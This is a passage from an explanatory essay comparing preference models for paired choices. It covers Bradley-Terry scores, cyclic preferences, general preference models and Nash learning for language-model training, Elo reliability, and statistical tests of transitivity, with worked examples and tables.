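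Their General Preference Model avoids both problems by processing each answer once and converting it into a vector. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers in answer A's vector, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those in answer B's, then

log-odds of A over B = λ₁(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) + λ₂(a₃b₄ − a₄b₃) + …

Each bracket is a disc game, like the ones that represent cycles between players. The weights λ depend on the prompt, so the qualities that matter for a poem can differ from those that matter for a piece of code. Swapping the two answers exactly reverses the sign of the log-odds.

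The table shows how often each model picked the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues built four artificial data sets with cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

| Test | Bradley-Terry reward model | General Preference Model |
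|---|---|---|
| Artificial cycles | 50.0% to 62.9% | 100% |
| RewardBench, built on a model with 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench, built on a model with 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.9% |

The results on artificial cycles confirm that the vectors can represent cyclic preferences, which a single score can't. Zhang and colleagues compare the reward model's accuracy to random guessing, but any ranking gets at most two of the three choices in a cycle right. If the three kinds of pair are equally common, no score can exceed 67%, so the reward model's 62.9% is close to the limit.

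Cycles can't explain the gains on RewardBench, because each question compares two answers to a separate prompt. A reward model could in principle get every question right. The gains may instead come from vectors being easier to train or generalising better to new answers. At 2 billion parameters, the General Preference Model makes about 30% fewer errors than the reward model, but at 8 billion it makes only 14% fewer. These figures use the best of four vector lengths, chosen by their results on the same benchmark. With two numbers per answer, the General Preference Model scores 80.3% at the smaller size and 91.4% at the larger.

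Munos and colleagues found a similarly small gain in predicting which of two summaries people chose. Their pairwise preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time at best, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size.

Better predictions also didn't clearly lead to better answers. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train a language model with 8 billion parameters, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares its answers with a reference model's. Their twelve comparisons covered two sizes of preference model, two training methods and three rounds of training. In all twelve, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate but also to longer answers. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length, and on that measure the General Preference Model did worse than the reward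 model in ten of the twelve. In one final round, for example, using the General Preference Model instead of the reward model raised the ordinary win rate from 44% to 48% but lowered the corrected rate from 42% to 38%, while the average answer grew from 2,151 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,582.

### Cycles that the usual data can't show

The strongest reason to give up rewards would be evidence that people's choices between answers often form cycles. The usual training data can't show how common cycles are. Observing a cycle requires people to compare three answers to the same prompt in all three pairs, but Sun and colleagues describe typical data in which each answer appears in only one comparison.

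The case for cycles therefore relies on studies of other kinds of choices. Chen and colleagues cite May's study of imaginary marriage partners, and Munos and colleagues cite Tversky's gambles. These studies show that cycles are possible, but not how often they occur when people compare a chatbot's answers. Majority cycles were rare in the snack and image choices that Si analysed.

An experimenter could measure the rate directly by taking several answers to each prompt and collecting many choices between each pair. Testing four answers to each of 100 prompts with 200 choices per pair would take 120,000 choices, not many more than the 92,820 that Munos and colleagues used for training. If the same people answered all the questions about a prompt, the data could also help distinguish cycles in one person's choices from disagreement between people.

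### Is an equilibrium the right target?

Even if cycles are common, an equilibrium may not be what users want. Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than the answer with the highest reward does. In their example with three groups, it gives each answer about a third of the time. But that example depends on a cycle. If 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium gives A every time.

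*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows why this matters when a model offers several answers and the user picks a favourite. In the 51:49 case, ten answers from the equilibrium policy would be ten copies of A, and 49% of users would still prefer a rival that offers B. A model that gave A and B equally often would almost always include both among ten answers. Cai and Zheng prove that a model offering k answers can satisfy at least k/(k + 1) of users on average against any rival that offers one answer (91% for ten answers), and that no method can guarantee more. The policy that achieves this is the equilibrium of a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to beat the answers of all the others at once.

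Averages can also hide failures. Suppose one answer beats every rival answer 60% of the time. Another beats nine tenths of the rivals 65% of the time but beats the remaining tenth only 15% of the time. Both win 60% of comparisons, so Nash learning treats them as equally good against these rivals. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. If the measure counted only the tenth of rivals each answer does worst against, the two answers would score 60% and 15%. They prove that a model can still learn the new equilibrium by playing against itself. In their experiments, this improved safety without a statistically significant drop in the overall win rate.

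Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object to the idea of preparing for the strongest opponent, which they call "intrinsically more pessimistic" than training on rewards. They propose a procedure that repeatedly replaces one answer with another:

1. Draw an answer x from the starting model.
2. Draw a new answer y, with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability of y multiplied by e^U(x, y). Here U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x, for example by the log-odds.
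3. Treat y as the current answer and repeat the second step.

The process is a Markov chain in which better answers are more likely to replace worse ones. When preferences form a cycle, it never settles on one answer, but the share of time it spends on each answer converges, and these shares become the new policy.

The table shows how the methods differ on the earlier cycle, in which people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 70%. It assumes that the starting model gives the three answers equally often. All the methods measure preference by log-odds, and an answer's reward is its average log-odds against the three answers.

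| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| Reward, with penalty | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Nash learning, with penalty | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Markov chain | 32% | 40% | 28% |

Without a penalty, reward training and Nash learning give completely different results. With a penalty of the strength used here, both give results within five percentage points of the Markov chain's, and all three methods favour B.

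Koriyama and Liang prove a more general version of this. If a score model describes the log-odds exactly, the three methods produce the same policy. If the score model is nearly right, the first step of either the Markov chain or a simple form of Nash learning gives almost the same policy as training on the average reward. The part of people's preferences that scores can't represent starts to matter at the second step, and later steps change the policy very little. A developer who uses a strong penalty to keep a model close to its starting point may therefore gain little from training without a reward score, even if some preferences are cyclic. The choice of method matters more when the penalty is weak and the cycles are strong.

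## When is a score the better model anyway?

A model's predictions can be wrong for two reasons. The model may be unable to represent the true choice probabilities, however much data it gets, or random variation in a limited sample may have thrown off its parameter estimates. A more flexible model reduces the first error but usually increases the second, because it has more parameters to estimate from the same choices. With few observed choices, a score model can therefore predict better than a more flexible model, even if only the flexible model could represent the true probabilities.

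### A hundred options and 2,000 comparisons

Suppose people make 2,000 choices between pairs drawn at random from 100 options. Of the 4,950 pairs, about 3,305 never come up, 1,335 come up once and 310 come up more than once. But each option appears in about 40 comparisons, so the choices provide much more information about each option than about each pair.

Suppose also that the true probabilities typically lie 20 percentage points from 50:50, and that the best possible scores would miss them by five points. A vector model, with a score and two more numbers for each option, can represent them exactly. If the analyst fits each model by maximum likelihood, a rule of thumb gives the error due to chance:

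average squared error ≈ average of P(1 − P) × free numbers in the model / number of comparisons

The average of P(1 − P) is 0.25 − 0.2² = 0.21. The additive model has 99 free numbers, so its squared error from chance is 0.21 × 99/2,000, and the square root of that is about 10 points. Adding the square of its five-point misfit before taking the root gives a typical error of 11 points. The vector model has about 300 free numbers, so its typical error from chance alone is 18 points.

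Raw frequencies do even worse, because a pair seen once gets a prediction of 0% or 100%. If the analyst predicts 50% for the unseen pairs, the typical error is 30 points. Predicting 50% for every pair would give an error of only 20 points.

| Comparisons | Additive scores | Vector model | Raw frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11 points | 18 points | 30 points |
| 20,000 | 6 points | 6 points | 26 points |
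| 200,000 | 5 points | 2 points | 7 points |
| 2,000,000 | 5 points | under 1 point | 2 points |

The vector model becomes more accurate than the scores at about 17,000 comparisons, and the raw frequencies do at about 400,000, or 80 per pair. If the best scores missed by two points instead of five, the vector model would need about 105,000 comparisons. The example assumes that the vector model fits exactly, which favours it, but pulling extreme estimates towards the middle would help both the vector model and the raw frequencies when data are scarce.

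### Ten thousand choices between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, had enough data to see this trade-off in human choices. They collected choices online for 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. The largest earlier data sets had fewer than 300 problems. They trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the problems and used them to predict the choices in the rest.

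Some of the networks gave each gamble a value based only on its own prizes and probabilities, then turned the two values into a choice probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. Others processed both gambles together. The table shows how often four of the models predicted the majority choice.

| Model | Looks at | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility curve | Each gamble alone | 81.4% |
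| Prospect theory with learned curves for prizes and probabilities | Each gamble alone | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Both gambles | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Both gambles | 84.8% |

Another network scored each gamble separately but could combine its prizes and probabilities in any way. It improved on prospect theory, but evaluating both gambles together brought a larger improvement.

That improvement required a lot of data. A quarter of the problems were enough to learn a utility curve that outperformed those proposed by economists and psychologists, but when the networks had only as many problems to learn from as earlier experiments had used, researchers' theories tended to beat them. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simple.

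The mixture of theories was almost as accurate as the unrestricted network and needed less data. It blends two utility curves and two probability curves, with weights that depend on both gambles. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, it uses a fixed choice probability instead of the curves. Such pairs were among those where the unrestricted network improved most on prospect theory. They involve no trade-off, so part of the improvement may reflect how easy the gambles are to compare rather than a change in what each one is worth.

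Later work suggests that some of the improvement may be specific to this experiment. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on either the online choices or laboratory choices, then tested them on both. A network trained on laboratory choices had a typical error of about 7 points on new laboratory problems but 17 on the online ones. The unrestricted network, trained on the online choices, had an error of about 12 points on new online problems and 14 to 17 on laboratory problems.

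Online participants chose clearly better gambles less reliably than laboratory participants did, as if some were guessing. When Thomas and colleagues added guessing and other noise to the laboratory network, its error on the online problems fell from 17 points to 12. Guessing pulls every choice probability towards 50:50 and so keeps it from reaching 0 or 1. A logistic curve can't represent this limit, so the flexible network may have predicted choices better partly because it learned how often people weren't paying attention.

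A flexible model can work with less data if it starts from a theory. The laboratory data covered only 150 problems, and a network trained on them alone fitted the noise. The laboratory network avoided this because it was first trained to reproduce the predictions of a psychological model, a method from *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). A model that compares the gambles directly can also be compact. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) searched for short formulas that fit the online choices. The best one used curves like those of prospect theory but made the choice depend on each gamble's advantage over the other.

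### Elo predicts well when its model is wrong

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their data sets. For most of the data sets, they fitted ratings to a random half of the games, then fitted the model to the other half with and without the first ratings as an added input. If the model were right, adding them would not help. This test found no misfit in votes comparing language models on Arena or in games between types of deck in the card game Hearthstone, but a test based on vectors found misfit in both.

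With millions of games, a statistical test can detect even a tiny misfit. The test result for chess implies that the extra information reduced the log loss by less than 0.0002 per game, compared with about 0.015 for the board game Go. Other kinds of misfit could be larger.

Tang and colleagues then used several methods to predict each game from the games before it. The table shows the average log loss, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.693. The pair frequencies start with five imaginary wins for each side, so one result can't produce an extreme prediction.

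| Data | Games per player | Elo | Vector model | Pair frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Language models | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

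Elo beat the vector model in four of the six games with few results per player. In chess and Go, the best method was TrueSkill, which also gives each player one score but tracks the uncertainty in that score. The StarCraft result differs from Lee and Chen's. Their more flexible method beat Bradley-Terry, but they split matches at random instead of predicting later matches from earlier ones.

Tang and colleagues explain the results by splitting the total loss into two parts. One is the loss a model would have had with the best fixed numbers, chosen after seeing all the games. The other, called regret, is the extra loss from learning those numbers as the games are played. Elo's average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and players' abilities change. The proof relies on a loss function in which every local minimum is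 also a global minimum, and the vector model's loss function doesn't have this property.

In simulations with 100,000 games, Elo did well with 1,000 players, while the vector model or the pair frequencies could do better with 100. In the real data, regret usually determined which method did best when there were fewer than about 1,000 games for every player in the pool. The average loss includes early games, so it favours methods that learn quickly. Flexibility would be less of a disadvantage for a model fitted once to a large archive.

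The last two rows of the table show that a more flexible model doesn't always help, even with plenty of data. Both data sets have about 180 results per pair. Vectors and pair frequencies both beat Elo for Hearthstone decks, but neither does for human votes on language models. Even with the best numbers chosen afterwards, vectors fit the votes barely better than scores do. Any departures from a score model in those votes are too small to matter much for prediction.

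### How the schedule can mislead

Good average predictions don't guarantee a good ranking, because Elo ratings can depend on who plays whom, as in the earlier three-player game. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that any schedule linking all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero.

They show that this set can differ between schedules by considering schedules with only one chain of games between any two players. The difference between two players' ratings is then the sum of the log-odds along the chain that connects them. If the log-odds aren't additive, two schedules that connect the same players by different chains can give different sums.

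An example from Tang and colleagues shows how badly this can go. Five players satisfy SST, with player 1 the best, and player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time. But only four pairs ever play:

| Pair | Win rate of the first player |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |

Player 2 would also beat player 5 99% of the time, but the two never play each other. Elo instead compares them through their results against player 4, which suggest that player 2 is only slightly stronger than player 5. Elo therefore rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2 and predicts that player 3 will win 98% of their games, when the true figure is 40%.

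More games on the same schedule would not help. The ratings also match all four observed win rates exactly, so nothing in the data shows that the model is wrong.

### Testing for lack of fit

A score model can fail a test only if the comparisons form a loop, because two chains of comparisons can then link the same options and disagree. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests for outcomes measured as numbers, such as margins of victory. The basic test fits scores by least squares, then squares the gap between each pair's average result and the difference in their scores. It adds up these squares, giving more weight to pairs compared more often, and checks how often chance alone would produce a total at least as large.

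In simulations with 30 options, 10 comparisons per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples, the paper's test detected the misfit 82% of the time. The classic test by Kendall and Smith, which counts cycles in the majority results, detected it only 8% of the time. Counting cycles ignores the size of each margin, so it misses departures from additivity that leave the ranking intact.

A loop of more than three options can be enough for detection under Singh and Davidov's formula, as in the earlier case of four options that each beat the next one 70% of the time. Their paper nonetheless says that detection requires three options compared in all three pairs.

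For yes-or-no choices, they suggest replacing the difference in scores with the Bradley-Terry probability, but they don't consider this fully satisfactory. If each pair has at most one comparison, their method requires the analyst to know in advance which options might break the model, or how noisy the results are. Similarly, Rastogi and colleagues prove that with one choice per pair from each of two populations, no test can compare the populations without some assumption about the choice probabilities. Checking is easier with repeated choices, because an analyst can use an ordinary goodness-of-fit test, as Kattner and Gast did for paintings and faces.

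Rejecting a score model doesn't mean a more flexible one will predict better. Singh and Davidov rejected additive scores in all nine NBA basketball seasons they tested. But a team involved in cycles one season had a 51% chance of being involved the next, compared with 39% for other teams. They conclude that which teams are in cycles this season doesn't reliably predict next season's misfit. For prediction, the most relevant check is to fit both models to earlier choices and compare them on later ones, including pairs of options that haven't been compared before.

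### Positive evidence for a ranking

Older tests of weak stochastic transitivity (WST) start by assuming that it holds, so a failure to reject it may only mean that there were too few data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) starts by assuming that WST does not hold, so rejecting that assumption is evidence that it does.

The test checks how strongly the data contradict each of the two possible cycles in every triple. With n choices per pair, a pair whose observed frequency x goes against the cycle contributes

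2n × (x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x))

and other pairs contribute nothing. The test adds up the contributions for each cycle and takes the smallest total. For a 5% test, this total must exceed 4.23.

Suppose people make 100 choices per pair and seem to rank the options A, B, C. Only the choices between A and C contradict the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. If people choose A over C 60 times, the total is 4.03, which is just too low, but 61 times gives 4.88. The choices in the other two pairs contradict the opposite cycle, and if 58 choices in each of these pairs favour the ranking, the total is 5.1. Choosing A over B 58 times, B over C 58 times and A over C 61 times is therefore enough to support WST.

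The threshold stays the same for any number of options, but every triple has to meet it. One observed cycle, even an accidental one, makes the smallest total zero. Two triples of Kattner and Gast's paintings violated WST, possibly by chance, so the test can't confirm WST for the paintings even though the Bradley-Terry model fits well. If people choose one option over another 51% of the time, as in one pair of Mellers's gambles, the test could need more than 10,000 choices per pair.

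The test also needs the same number of choices for every pair. With 100 options, 100 choices per pair would require 495,000 choices, far more than the 2,000 in the first example. Toyoda leaves a similar test for strong stochastic transitivity (SST) to future work. If the data pass the WST test, that supports using methods that need only a ranking, such as testing the current winner against each new option in turn, but it doesn't show that scores fit the choices.

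### Which model for which purpose?

The table compares the main model families, using 100 options to show how many numbers each must estimate.

| Model | Assumption | Numbers to estimate | Untested pairs | Computation | Ranking | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive scores | Differences in score determine choices | 99 | Predicts all linked pairs | Easy | Yes | Wrong for particular pairs; depends on the schedule |
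| Ranking only (SST) | A better option does at least as well against every rival | 4,950, in a fixed order | Borrows from similar options | Fast methods lose some accuracy | Yes | Some pairs are harder to compare |
| Comparison difficulty | Difference in value divided by distance | 100 values and a rule for distance | Predicts them if attributes determine distance | Moderate | Yes, by value | Wrong distance rule; choices that violate MST |
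| Two groups with scores | Each group has its own scores | 199 | Predicts them | May stop at a false peak | One per group | Pairs don't reveal the groups |
| Scores with short vectors | Departures from scores follow a few patterns | About 300 | Predicts them | May stop at a false peak | Only if there is no cycle | Fits noise in sparse data |
| Pairwise preference model | Similar pairs produce similar choices | Depends on the network | Predicts them from the options' features | Heavy; one run per pair | Needs a voting rule | Unfamiliar kinds of options |
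| Raw frequencies | None | 4,950 | No prediction | Trivial | Needs a voting rule | Noise |

Scores are usually the best choice for predicting untested pairs from a few thousand comparisons, or for rating players whose abilities change. Win rates are enough for ranking options by average performance on a balanced schedule. If the options have known attributes, calculating scores from those attributes can further reduce the number of unknowns and extend the predictions to new options.

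Explaining why people choose as they do requires a different model, even if it predicts no better. To learn whether some comparisons are hard or whether people disagree, an analyst needs repeated answers from identifiable people and models that distinguish these causes. Vectors and pairwise preference models are most useful when there are many comparisons and a good reason to expect matchup effects, as with decks in a card game. To pick a winner from a cycle, an analyst can apply a maximal lottery, but only after estimating the choice probabilities well.

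When an analyst has some data on a particular pair, they can take a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prediction from the scores. If the predictions are typically off by five percentage points, as in the first example, the observed frequency should get equal weight after about 84 choices. After ten choices, it should get a weight of only about 11%.
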